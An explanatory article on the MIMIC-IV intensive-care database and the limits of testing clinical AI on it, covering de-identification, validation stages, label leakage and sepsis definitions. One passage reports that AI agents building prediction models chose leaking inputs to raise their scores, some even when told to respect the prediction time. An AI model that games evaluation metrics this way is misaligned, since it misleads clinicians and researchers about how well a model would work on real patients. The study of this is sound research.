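# What retrospective intensive-care datasets such as MIMIC-IV can and cannot show about clinical AI before deployment

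## What MIMIC-IV is and how clinical AI is tested on it

MIMIC-IV, the fourth version of the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, is a public database of hospital records. It covers patients treated in the emergency department or intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, between 2008 and 2022. A team from the hospital and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) removes or alters details that could identify patients, then releases the data to researchers who complete a training course and sign a data use agreement.

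Much of the published research on AI for intensive care uses MIMIC-IV or its predecessors. The models estimate a patient's risk of dying, predict complications such as kidney failure or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), suggest treatments, or extract information from clinical notes. MIMIC-IV is retrospective, meaning that researchers analyse records that hospital staff made earlier for care and billing. Each release is also static, so it doesn't gain new patients or change in response to a model's output. Researchers can therefore measure how well a model would have predicted what happened to past patients. A good result is hard to interpret, however, because it doesn't show whether the model would work on future patients or improve their outcomes.

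### Where the records come from

*MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), the page that accompanies version 3.1 of the database, describes two source systems. The hospital-wide electronic health record supplies the "hosp" module, which contains laboratory results, microbiology cultures, medication orders, transfers between wards and billing codes. MetaVision, the bedside information system in intensive care, supplies the "icu" module, which contains infusions, fluid outputs, procedures and the observations that nurses chart.

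The team builds the database in three steps. It first lists everyone who entered the emergency department or an intensive care unit during the period, excluding children and people on a list for enhanced protection, and keeps only the listed patients' records. It then reorganises the tables to make analysis easier but does not correct the values, so researchers have to deal with implausible entries. Finally, it de-identifies the data by replacing the identifiers of patients, hospitalisations and intensive-care stays with random numbers, using an algorithm to remove names and similar details from free text, and shifting every date.

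MIMIC-IV covers 364,627 people, with 546,028 hospitalisations and 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people. Despite its name, fewer than one in five people in the dataset ever entered intensive care, and 141,175 people only visited the emergency department and went home. Free-text discharge summaries and radiology reports, emergency-department observations and chest X-rays are in separate datasets that researchers can link to the main one. Linking narrows the population, sometimes considerably. The X-rays, for example, cover only emergency-department patients from 2011 to 2016.

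### What the preparation removes or alters

The largest change is to dates, which are moved to between 2100 and 2200 by a single random offset for each patient. Two blood tests taken four hours apart from the same patient remain four hours apart. But two people with admissions in "2130" may have entered the hospital a decade apart, and two people who were in neighbouring beds on the same night have unrelated dates, so nobody can work out from MIMIC-IV how full a unit was on a given shift.

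To show roughly when patients were treated, the team assigns each one a real three-year window, from 2008–2010 to 2020–2022. If a patient's reference year is 2158 and the window is 2011–2013, any of that patient's admissions dated 2158 took place between 2011 and 2013. Researchers can therefore compare earlier with later patients only coarsely.

The MIMIC-IV team combines hospital and state death records, then deletes any date of death more than a year after the patient's last discharge. A missing date therefore means either that the patient lived at least a year after that discharge or that neither source recorded the death. Adding the state records in version 2.0, in 2022, raised the number of intensive-care patients with a date of death from 8,223 to 23,844. A study of one-year mortality on the previous version would have missed roughly two thirds of these deaths.

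The MIMIC-IV team also makes smaller changes to the data. It lists everyone over 89 as 91, because US privacy rules treat such ages as identifying, and removes the social history section from discharge summaries. It also withholds a set of patients for its own tests and leaves out the audit trails, which record who opened or changed a record and when.

### Barlas on the documentation

Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, found the texts describing MIMIC-IV short on detail and in places contradictory. Johnson and colleagues write that "data cleaning steps were not performed", but Barlas counts merging duplicate patients, de-identifying the data and deleting audit trails as cleaning, and asks what other steps the team may have thought too minor to mention. One document describes the gender variable as the patient's "genotypical sex" and another as "administrative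 gender", and neither explains how the hospital collected it.

MIMIC's official documentation also contradicts its release page. The documentation page *Patient identifiers* lists patients over 89 as aged 300, while the release page lists them as 91. According to *Patient identifiers*, a patient who leaves intensive care and returns within 24 hours keeps the same stay number, but the release page counts the two visits as separate stays. Anyone predicting readmission to intensive care needs to know which account of stays is correct, and can only find out by looking at the data.

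Barlas's point about timestamps is the most directly relevant to AI. Each bedside measurement carries the time at which staff charted it and the time at which they confirmed it. Nurses often enter an observation from 04:23 under 04:00, a habit left over from paper charts. Their colleagues know to allow for this, but a model's simulated prediction at 04:10 would use the 04:23 value, which nobody had yet measured. Heart rate and the other continuous vital signs usually carry their true time, and researchers can use the confirmation time instead of the charted time. Barlas advises against any model that depends on exact timestamps.

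A related complaint is that MIMIC-IV lacks the audit trails that record who looked at what, even though what staff do is itself informative. Barlas cites research at two large Boston hospitals in which the ordering and timing of laboratory tests were more closely associated with survival than the results were. MIMIC-IV does keep the orders and their times.

Barlas also objects that the hospital's review board waived patients' consent, and would prefer a smaller dataset whose patients could opt out. The critique is based entirely on reading documents. Barlas did not measure how much any of these flaws changes a model's score, and some of the contradictions look more like outdated web pages than faults in the data. Even so, two teams who read different pages can build different datasets from the same files without noticing.

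### A typical study

*Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research* (Kallout, Lamer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,307 clinical papers published up to August 2022 that used open intensive-care databases. Most used MIMIC-III, the previous version, and 197 used MIMIC-IV. A little under half of the papers aimed at prediction, and these used much the same method.

Suppose a team wants to predict, 24 hours after a patient enters intensive care, whether that patient will die in the hospital. The team first applies inclusion and exclusion rules, and the patients who remain are its cohort. It might keep only adults whose first intensive-care stay lasted at least a day and who have the necessary laboratory results. Many teams narrow the cohort further to a single disease. The median paper in Kallout and colleagues' review had 4,282 participants.

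The team then defines the outcome. Death was the main outcome in 67% of the papers, understandably, since it is recorded more or less directly, whereas researchers have to infer sepsis from other entries using a rule. The team also gathers inputs, such as age, vital signs and blood results from the first 24 hours. It has to leave out anything that reveals the outcome and would not exist at the moment of prediction. Including such information is an error called label leakage.

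The team next splits the patients at random, often with four fifths for training and one fifth for testing. The split should be by patient because MIMIC-IV has about three intensive-care stays for every two intensive-care patients. Splitting by stay would put some people in both groups, so the model would be tested on some of the patients it was trained on. The team then fits a model to the training group. Nearly half of the prediction papers used a regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and 40% used a neural network (some tried both). Finally, the team runs the model on the test group and reports how well it did, most commonly with the AUROC, which 73% of the prediction papers gave.

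The prediction models in the review by Kallout and colleagues had a median AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for the severity scores that doctors already use at the bedside. Some of this gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The two medians come from different sets of studies, since the review counted 594 prediction papers and only 129 uses of a bedside score for comparison. Teams also choose their own cohorts and tune their own models to the hospital's data, while the bedside scores were developed elsewhere and are used with fixed weights.

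None of this work requires contact with a hospital, which must be part of why it is popular; the release page for MIMIC-IV lists 5,673 citing publications. But in July 2025 PhysioNet, the MIT-run repository that hosts the database, blocked certain controlled-access datasets for users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, to comply with a US Justice Department rule. *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025), PhysioNet's notice about the change, does not list the datasets. If MIMIC-IV is among them, the rule shuts out researchers in China, who led 53% of the papers that Kallout and colleagues reviewed.

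### What the numbers mean

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if a model gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients who died, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three who survived, there are six ways to pair a death with a survivor. The model ranks five of the pairs correctly, all but 0.4 against 0.5, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, which is close to the median in the literature.

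Dividing all five scores by ten keeps them in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but the model now gives a 9% risk of death to a patient it previously gave 90%. This change does affect calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 have the outcome. Doctors who act on the predicted risk itself, and not only on the ranking, need the model to be well calibrated.

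Researchers check calibration much less often than they report AUROC. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* (2026) covers ten studies that used a public database of children in intensive care, and only three formally reported calibration.

The third measure concerns alarms. A hospital that wants an alert has to pick a threshold, and the threshold fixes two rates. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome for whom the alert fires, and specificity is the share of patients without it for whom the alert stays silent. What a nurse experiences is a different quantity, the positive predictive value, or the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on both rates and on how common the outcome is:

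positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose the alert has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 and runs on 1,000 patients. In one cohort 30% of patients have the outcome, and in the other 3% do.

| Of 1,000 patients | Outcome in 30% | Outcome in 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 300 | 30 |
| Correct alerts | 240 | 24 |
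| Patients without the outcome | 700 | 970 |
| False alerts | 140 | 194 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 63% | 11% |

When prevalence falls, the same model at the same threshold goes from being right about nearly two in three of the patients it flags to being wrong about roughly nine in ten. Researchers using MIMIC-IV set the prevalence when they choose a cohort, and deaths are much more common among patients with septic shock than on a general ward. The example may also make the model look better than it would in practice, because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed when both can shift with the mix of patients. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) raises the same problem in research on lung complications around surgery, where the complications are rare but most studies report AUROC as their main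 result.

### The ladder of evidence

Researchers often rank the ways of testing a clinical model. The lowest is internal validation, which tests the model on held-out patients from the same source as the training data, like the one-fifth split above. External validation tests the finished model on data from a different hospital or dataset, where its performance may drop because of dataset shift, a difference between the data it was built on and the data it is used on.

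The higher levels of testing need a working hospital. In a silent trial, the model runs on live data while its output stays hidden from the staff who treat the patients. This can expose problems that no stored dataset contains, such as inputs that arrive late or not at all, predictions that take too long, and more alerts than staff could answer. Prospective validation tests the model on patients as they arrive, with the model and the analysis fixed beforehand. A silent trial that fixes both beforehand is also a prospective validation. The highest level is the impact study, which tests whether care or patient outcomes change when staff use the model. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) warns that a system that only runs alongside care has influenced no decision, so the word "prospective" is not evidence of benefit.

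According to *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (2026), a paper on AI for gynaecological cancer, the ladder should not be read as a single hierarchy for every application, because a tool that outlines a tumour needs partly different evidence from one that recommends a treatment.

MIMIC-IV can be used for the first two stages of testing, internal and external validation. A team can hold out some of its patients for internal validation, or use the whole database to test a model developed at another hospital. It can also test a model trained on MIMIC-IV on one of the other public intensive-care datasets. The eICU Collaborative Research Database has about 200,000 stays from 208 US hospitals. AmsterdamUMCdb has 23,106 admissions to one Dutch academic centre, and HiRID has nearly 34,000 admissions to Bern University Hospital in Switzerland, with a data entry every two minutes. The PIC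 database covers 12,881 patients at a children's hospital in China. All of these datasets are static too, so even by combining them a team can't run a silent trial, which needs live data.

### How far the field has climbed

In *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,263 studies from July 2020 to June 2024 on AI for adult intensive care. They graded each study on a nine-level scale of technical readiness that NASA first devised. Of the 1,215 studies that developed a model, 562 (46%) used some version of MIMIC. Another 37% used records from the research team's own hospital, and 6% used eICU.

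Of the 1,263 studies, 74% stopped at development, with internal validation at best. Another 302 (24%) got as far as external validation. Only 25 (2%) put a model into a clinical environment, where five ran it silently, five tested whether using it was feasible, and 15 measured its effectiveness. None described a model in routine use. The review also covered 30 studies of generative AI and 40 of reinforcement learning (a method that learns a course of treatment by trial and reward), and none of those models had entered a clinical workflow.

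The share of studies with external validation, an intermediate step toward clinical use, rose from 14% in 2020 to 34% in 2024. Over the same years, the share that reached the clinic rose only from 1% to 3%.

These are counts of papers, and Berkhout and colleagues did not track individual models through development, so 2% is not the share of models that succeed. The figure may well understate hospitals' use of these systems, because a hospital can install a commercial product without publishing anything, and the review left out systems that also cover ordinary wards. One of those, a model based on nursing records, reduced patient deterioration in a cluster-randomised trial. The review's literature search is also more than two years old. Still, only a great many unpublished successes would change the finding that the field builds far more models than it tries out.

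Models that reach the clinic also have different aims from the rest. About a third of the studies at the lower levels predicted mortality, but none of the 25 in clinical settings did. One likely reason, given in *Practical guide to building machine learning-based clinical prediction models using imbalanced datasets* (2024), is that a mortality model can perform very well and still be useless if knowing that a patient is likely to die does not change what the doctor does next. Thirteen of the 25 analysed images or video, which MIMIC-IV's two modules do not contain.

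## Information that was not available when the prediction had to be made

A model can score well on MIMIC-IV by using information that nobody had when the prediction had to be made. This error, called label leakage, appears in many published studies, and the usual test on held-out patients does not reveal it.

### What counts as leakage

The label is the outcome a model has to predict. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, a set of automated checks on clinical prediction models, turn the requirement that inputs be available in time into a rule. Each task has a fixed prediction time, and each input has a time at which it became available:

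A = 1 if the input's time ≤ the prediction time, otherwise A = 0

A model may use only inputs that were available when the prediction had to be made. An input computed from other inputs qualifies only if all of them were available by then, so a risk score is excluded if even one of its components became available later. Engineered inputs with undocumented sources are also excluded.

A model may use an input only if it was available when the prediction had to be made, however well it predicts the outcome. A scan showing a large brain haemorrhage and a billing code for brain death both strongly predict death. If the radiologist reported the scan two hours after the patient arrived, a model making its prediction at 24 hours may use it. The model may not use the billing code, because codes are assigned after the patient has left or died.

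Leakage also differs from overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in the training data that do not recur in other patients. Testing on held-out patients reveals overfitting because the model's score drops. Leakage affects the training and test records alike, because the same hospital's staff completed both after the fact. A larger cohort reduces overfitting but not leakage, and the score of a model with leakage stays high until someone runs it on patients who are still in the hospital.

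Splitting the data by patient does not remove information recorded after the prediction had to be made. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (2026) examines 29,083 X-rays that an earlier study had paired with laboratory results and vital signs. The X-rays had only 9,821 distinct sets of these values, almost one per patient, so a model could recognise a patient it had trained on and copy the label. Splitting by patient removed that problem, but the earlier study's code had taken each value from the first row of an unsorted list for the admission, so some values may date from after the X-ray. The values in the released data are still misaligned.

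### How a finished record loses the order of events

Billing codes are the clearest example. According to MIMIC's documentation for its table of diagnoses, *diagnoses_icd*, trained staff determine the diagnoses billed at discharge by reading signed clinical notes. The table has columns for the patient, the hospitalisation, the code, the coding version and the code's rank in the list, but none for time.

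Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, describe a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors diagnose appendicitis, the patient goes into septic shock, and several days later the patient has a cardiac arrest and dies. On the first day, the record contains only abdominal pain. The finished record lists appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest under the same hospitalisation, without showing when each occurred.

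Laboratory results do have times, two for each result. MIMIC's *labevents* page, which describes the laboratory table, defines `charttime` as usually the time when staff took the specimen and `storetime` as the time when the result became available in the laboratory system, and so to the people providing care. Suppose a model makes a prediction at 06:00 for a patient who has had two tests for potassium, which can stop the heart if there is too much of it in the blood.

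| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse takes the sample (`charttime`) | 00:10 | 05:20 |
| Laboratory files the result (`storetime`) | 01:22 | 06:32 |
| Potassium, mmol/L | 4.2 (normal) | 6.4 (dangerous) |
| Does the model get it if the team filters by sample time? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the model get it if the team filters by filing time? | Yes | No |

In MIMIC-IV, the `charttime` of a laboratory result is the time the sample was taken. If a model makes its prediction at 06:00 and is given everything with an earlier `charttime`, it can receive results that no doctor could have read yet. For example, a result from blood drawn at 05:18 would not be available until 06:30 if it took 72 minutes, the median delay for laboratory results in MIMIC-IV. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test of diagnosis at hospital admission, reports this figure and a median delay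 of 1.8 hours for radiology reports. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) reports that a positive microbiology culture result often arrives more than a day after the blood sample is taken.

The filing time can also be misleading. The same guide warns that an extracted timestamp may reflect the last change to an entry rather than its creation. Suppose the laboratory discovers at 07:15 that blood cells had burst in the second tube, which falsely raises potassium, and overwrites 6.4 with 4.3. Between 06:32 and 07:15, the staff were treating a patient whose potassium appeared to be 6.4. The MIMIC-IV table stores only one value and one filing time for each result, so it cannot keep the earlier version. If the row kept the first filing time, a model would receive the corrected value before anyone had it. If the row took the later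 time, the model would not receive the 6.4 that the staff had already acted on.

Other leaks come from fields that describe the whole stay. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) predicts death in MIMIC-IV from the first 48 hours of intensive care. An audit of the study's previous version found that the inputs included the total length of the intensive-care stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. The new results replace all the earlier ones. *AgentEHR* (2026), a test of AI agents on hospital records, removes the times of discharge and death and the discharge destination because these are also unknown until the stay ends.

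The way a team cuts up the records can also create a leak, even when every entry has an accurate time. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common design for predicting sepsis, in which the records of patients with sepsis end when it begins, while everyone else's run to discharge. Patients typically come off a ventilator near discharge, so the model learns to treat coming off a ventilator as a sign of "no sepsis".

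Converting the data can make matters worse by adding false times. According to reprodicu's *WIP OMOP CDM v5 4 FORMAT*, the notes for a project that puts several intensive-care datasets into a shared format, the conversion assigns diagnosis codes to the end of each intensive-care stay. If a patient leaves intensive care on day 3 and goes home on day 10, the codes from day 10 appear a week early. Anyone predicting what happens on the ward will therefore include these codes even if they filter the converted data by time.

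### Models given nothing but diagnosis codes

Ramadan and colleagues trained three common kinds of model to predict death in the hospital from the codes alone, deliberately leaving out vital signs, laboratory results and drugs. They used 422,534 hospital admissions of 180,640 patients from version 2.2 of MIMIC-IV, almost every admission that had codes. They sorted the admissions by date into 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, and removed training patients from the tuning and test sets. This order may not be truly chronological because MIMIC-IV shifts each patient's dates separately, but that matters little here.

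The AUROC was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.971 for a random forest and 0.973 for XGBoost (the last two combine many decision trees). The most influential inputs show why the scores were so high. The logistic regression gives each code an odds ratio, the factor by which the code multiplies the odds of death when the other codes stay the same. The odds ratio was about 390 for bleeding around the brain with deep coma, 220 for cardiac arrest, 113 for brain death and 98 for a palliative-care encounter. Palliative care and a do-not-resuscitate order ranked first and second in the random forest, and the do-not-resuscitate order ranked first in XGBoost. A patient who receives the brain-death code has died, so that code records the outcome the models were meant to predict.

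Other codes are harder to interpret. The logistic regression also gave high odds ratios to rare codes such as acute maxillary sinusitis, probably because a few patients who had them happened to die. XGBoost's seventeenth most important code was a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that coders list minor problems like this when a patient has nothing worse, so the code indicates a stable patient. This is a guess, because XGBoost's importance score does not show whether a code raises or lowers the risk.

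Ramadan and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the conditions known at admission, so we cannot tell how much of the 0.97 comes from hindsight and how much from serious illnesses that were already obvious when patients arrived. The score is also not comparable with the median of 0.84 that Kallout and colleagues found in intensive-care research, because Ramadan and colleagues included every hospital admission. Only 2.0% of these ended in death, so most of the patients were easy to rank as low risk. The abstract reports 8,573 patients who died and the main text 8,417 admissions that ended in death, which is a small inconsistency because a patient can die only once. These caveats do not make the models valid, because the models depend heavily on codes that do not exist until the outcome is known.

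In the second half of the study, Ramadan and colleagues measured how often researchers do this. In November 2024, they searched Google Scholar for prediction studies on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV and took the 50 with the most citations per year for each database. Of these 100 studies, 92 predicted something that happened during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that admission as inputs.

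Ramadan and colleagues stress that the documentation for both databases contains explicit warnings against the practice. The warning on the *diagnoses_icd* page is only a statement of when and how coders assign the codes, so readers have to draw the conclusion themselves, though it is hard to miss.

The 40% is the share of studies that used codes. The review did not rerun any of the 37 models, so it could not measure how much the codes inflated their performance. A model that takes only "has diabetes" from the codes probably gains little, while one that takes "septic shock" may gain a great deal. The review may also have missed other leakage, because it looked only for codes and would not have noticed a study that used total length of stay or filtered laboratory results by the wrong time. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that leakage is at least as common in studies of private hospital data,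 where outsiders cannot inspect the records and often cannot inspect the analysis code, but they acknowledge that they have no evidence for this.

### Why a good score attracts leaks

Leaking inputs get into models partly because researchers and software choose inputs by how much they raise the score. When Bao and colleagues ran a simple procedure that adds whichever input improves the AUROC most, it picked the leaking ones. AI agents that build models did the same. In September 2026, agents running on DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra each chose leaking inputs in all 10 runs without an instruction to respect the prediction time, and in none of 10 with it. The instruction was less reliable with the models tested a month earlier, when GPT-4o leaked in 4 of 10 runs despite it and DeepSeek-chat in 9. Claude Fable 5.1 did not leak with or without the instruction, though Bao and colleagues tested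 it only in a chat. Filtering inputs by name did not keep out the leaking ones, but tracing each input to its source did.

A leak can also greatly inflate a model's positive predictive value while barely changing its AUROC. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients die, and a model without the leak ranks 20 survivors above all the deaths and the other 960 below them. Each death outranks 960 of the 980 survivors, so the AUROC is 0.98. A leak that moves every death to the top raises it only to 1.00. But to catch all 20 deaths, the model without the leak has to flag 40 patients, half of whom die, while the model with the leak flags only the 20 who die. Bao and colleagues consistently found that removing the leaks lowered the AUROC only slightly but lowered the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages the positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity, much more. On their artificial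 hospital records, that area fell from 0.45 to 0.27.

### Diabetes, a do-not-resuscitate order and a broken hip

Diabetes is chronic, and Ramadan and colleagues accept that doctors can be assumed to know about conditions carried over from earlier visits. A diabetes code from a previous hospitalisation therefore passes the timing rule, with the small reservation that hospitals sometimes revise codes in disputes with insurers. If the code appears only in the current stay, the finished record cannot show whether the patient arrived with the diagnosis or was diagnosed on day 5. A dated list of the medicines the patient takes at home, one of the inputs that Li and colleagues use, may resolve the question. Relying on earlier visits also makes a patient who is new to the hospital look healthier than one who has been there before, because the new patient has no earlier codes.

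A do-not-resuscitate order is harder to judge. A billing code for the order has no timestamp, so it can't be shown to have been available when the prediction was made. An order dated before the prediction was available, but it may add little useful information. Doctors often agree on such an order with a patient or family because they already expect the patient to die, and the order makes death more likely by ruling out resuscitation. A model that relies on it repeats the doctors' judgement back to them. The same would be true of a sepsis model that relies on the first dose of antibiotics, and *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* classes information about treatment as a subtle leak.

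*A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that the common "no time machine rule" is too simple, and that researchers should also consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of a prediction. For example, a manager comparing death rates between units could reasonably adjust for early do-not-resuscitate orders, but a model that uses the order as an input is no help to a doctor deciding whether to discuss one with a family.

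*Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, uses another definition that does not depend on time. It counts as leakage any input that is derived from the outcome or caused by it. The models used answers to the same questionnaire that determined the label, so they reconstructed the scoring rule. The timing rule would not have excluded these answers, because they were all available before the prediction had to be made.

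Emergency department staff know that a patient has a broken hip before the diagnosis code is entered. The codes for hip and shoulder-blade fractures are both among XGBoost's twenty most important. Excluding them makes the test too harsh, because it withholds information that any nurse could have provided. It is better to take the fracture from a source available when the prediction is made, such as the radiology report.

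Some hospital datasets flag the diagnoses present on admission, and Bao and colleagues use such flags to decide what a model may see in their Chinese records. MIMIC-IV has no such flags. Ramadan and colleagues point out that coders add these flags after assigning the codes, so they also rely on hindsight. In the abdominal pain example, the appendicitis was present on admission, but nobody had diagnosed it yet.

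Even among diagnoses that belong to the emergency visit, many rely on information that was not available at admission. Li and colleagues had a language model compare 242,729 of these diagnoses with the evidence on file at admission. It found direct support for 33%, indirect support for 37% and none for 30%, often because the diagnosis depended on later tests or on another hospital's records. Four experts rechecked 1,000 visits, and at least three agreed with the model in 76% of cases, so the percentages are approximate.

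### What researchers can repair

Most of the large leaks have simple remedies. Ramadan and colleagues advise teams to fix the prediction time before choosing inputs, check with clinicians whether each input was known by then, and filter entries by the time the system stored them. They also want each paper to state where its inputs come from and when they become available. A team using MIMIC-IV can replace codes from the current stay with codes from earlier stays, and remove length of stay, discharge details and any laboratory summary that covers the whole admission. It should also avoid using discharge codes to choose the cohort. A study of "patients with sepsis at 24 hours" that selects patients by discharge code includes people whom nobody suspected of having sepsis at 24 hours, and cleaning the inputs will not correct that.

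Where filing times are missing or doubtful, a team can exclude the most recent results. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* describes models that estimate a blood result for a given hour without using blood-gas or metabolic results from that hour or the one before, since these might not be back from the laboratory.

Li and colleagues applied the stricter filter by switching from sample time to filing time, which removed 2.7% of the laboratory results and 19.3% of the radiology reports and changed the input for about a quarter of the visits. The F1 score of their best model, which combines the share of its diagnoses that were right with the share of recorded diagnoses it found, fell from 0.546 to 0.512. The best model without special training scored 0.385, so the ranking did not change. *TWICE* (2026), a study of a model that forecasts the course of intensive-care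 patients, found an even smaller effect. About 10% of its clinical notes carried a time earlier than their creation, and moving every note to its filing time lowered the average AUROC of a simpler comparison model from 0.8444 to 0.8434. The model saw only the type of each note, not its text, which must partly explain why the drop was so small.

Delays of an hour or two in results seem to matter far less than the use of discharge codes, at least for a single prediction about a distant outcome. They should matter more for an alarm that updates every hour and predicts events a few hours away, because a late potassium result could be the only warning sign.

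### What nobody can reconstruct

A filing time records when a result reached the laboratory system. Audit trails have been removed from MIMIC-IV, so no field records when a doctor read the result. The laboratory may have telephoned about a dangerous value before filing it, or the result may have gone unread until the morning round. Comparing a model with "what the doctors knew" at 06:00 therefore requires an assumption about when they learned the results.

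Bedside observations can be confirmed before or after their charted time. MIMIC's guide to the time fields of MIMIC-III gives the examples of a heart rate charted at 04:00 but confirmed at 04:40, and a consciousness score charted at 04:00 but confirmed at 03:50. Filtering by confirmation time would withhold the heart rate until 04:40, even though it was on the monitor at 04:00. Whether that is right depends on whether the hospital would connect the model to the monitor or to the confirmed record, which past data cannot show.

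MIMIC also rarely records when a doctor made a diagnosis. The emergency department's table of diagnoses has no times, so Li and colleagues use the time of admission instead. During a stay, doctors keep a problem list, which is a running list of the patient's conditions. Johnson and colleagues added the one from the intensive-care system to MIMIC in 2022, although Ramadan and colleagues write that MIMIC has none. But nurses enter most of its items at shift changes, around 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., and most items concern the care plan, so the list rarely shows when anyone first suspected a disease.

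Finally, a result takes time to get from the laboratory system to the model. This delay depends on the hospital's software, and a team can measure it only by connecting the model to a live feed.

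## How outcomes such as sepsis are defined from the record

MIMIC-IV has no field for whether or when a patient developed sepsis. It contains only evidence of what staff suspected, measured and did, so researchers use a rule to infer sepsis from that evidence. The details of the rule determine which patients count as cases, when their sepsis is considered to have begun, and how well a model appears to predict it.

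### Turning a definition into a rule

Sepsis-3, the consensus definition from 2016, describes sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction from a dysregulated response to infection. Hospitals don't record either part directly, so researchers use other recorded data as proxies.

Researchers use a doctor's suspicion of infection in place of infection itself, and they infer that suspicion from a culture (a sample, often of blood, in which the laboratory tries to grow bacteria) and a dose of antibiotics given close together. The antibiotic must follow the culture within 72 hours, or the culture must follow the antibiotic within 24. The earlier of the two marks the time of suspicion. Researchers measure organ dysfunction as a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which grades each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. The rise must fall within a window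 around the time of suspicion, usually from 48 hours before it to 24 hours after. *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit*, an early study on MIMIC-III, uses this window and takes the first hour of the rise as the onset of sepsis.

Other teams shorten the window to 24 hours before suspected infection and 12 hours after. A patient whose only rise in SOFA score came 30 hours before the first culture counts as having sepsis only under the longer window.

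Teams must also choose the baseline from which they measure a rise. Suppose a patient's hourly scores in the window are 4, 2, 3 and 4. Teams that compare each score with the first one find no rise, so they don't count the patient as having sepsis. Teams that compare it with the lowest score so far find a rise of two points in the fourth hour. Many teams assume that everyone started from 0, which puts the onset in the first hour. This assumption most affects people with chronic disease. Someone on long-term dialysis can score four kidney points every day, so any treated infection counts as sepsis. *Comparison of automated sepsis identification methods* found that a method that accounts for existing conditions produced roughly half as many false positives as Sepsis-3.

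Missing tests also affect the outcome. *MGP-AttTCN*, which describes a sepsis model built on MIMIC-III, counts an untested organ as healthy, whereas an earlier team whose code it adapts computes no total score if any component is missing. If untested organs count as healthy, a patient whose liver was failing on arrival but was first tested on day 2 gains the liver points on day 2, so the sepsis onset depends on when somebody ordered the test.

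### How many patients have sepsis

The choice of definition can matter even more than these details. Researchers applied Sepsis-3 and five other methods to the same 11,791 adult intensive-care admissions in Boston from 2008 to 2012.

| Method | Admissions with sepsis |
|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 49.1% |
| Surveillance definition of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | 31.9% |
| Angus method (billing codes) | 28.6% |
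| Martin method (billing codes) | 14.7% |
| US federal quality measure | 11.0% |
| Explicit sepsis billing codes | 9.0% |

The groups also differ in how ill they are. Among patients with explicit sepsis codes, 30.1% died in the hospital, compared with 14.5% of the Sepsis-3 group.

Teams that use Sepsis-3 can still disagree about onset, because the definition doesn't specify whether sepsis begins with the organ failure, the suspicion of infection or whichever comes first. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* tried all three rules on MIMIC-III, and the number of admissions with sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178. Changing the rule moved the AUROC by up to 6 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by 1 to 5. The best of the three models scored lower under the hardest rule than the worst did under the easiest. Most of the difference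 between rules arose because the study left out patients who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, and an earlier onset excludes more of them. When it excluded the same patients under each rule, the differences shrank. The length of the definition's time window changed the size of the cohort considerably but hardly affected the scores.

Exclusions probably also explain much of a larger discrepancy between two studies of MIMIC-IV version 2.0. *The correlation study between blood urea nitrogen to serum albumin ratio* reports 34,899 Sepsis-3 cases, while *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) reports 3,730 among 67,056 stays. The first study counts anyone with a suspected infection and a SOFA score of 2 or more, whereas the second requires a rise in the score and excludes patients whose sepsis began within four hours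 of admission. If most patients with sepsis already have it when they arrive, a model that predicts onset applies to only a small minority of them.

The SOFA score has also changed, with an updated version, SOFA-2, published in October 2025. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied both versions to 74,615 patients with suspected infection in MIMIC-IV, eICU and AmsterdamUMCdb. The two versions gave the same diagnosis for 90% of patients. Another 6.8% had sepsis only under the new version and 3.5% only under the old one. Among patients who had sepsis under both, the hour of onset differed in 39%. One cause is that a low dose of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, scores three points under the old version and two under the new one.

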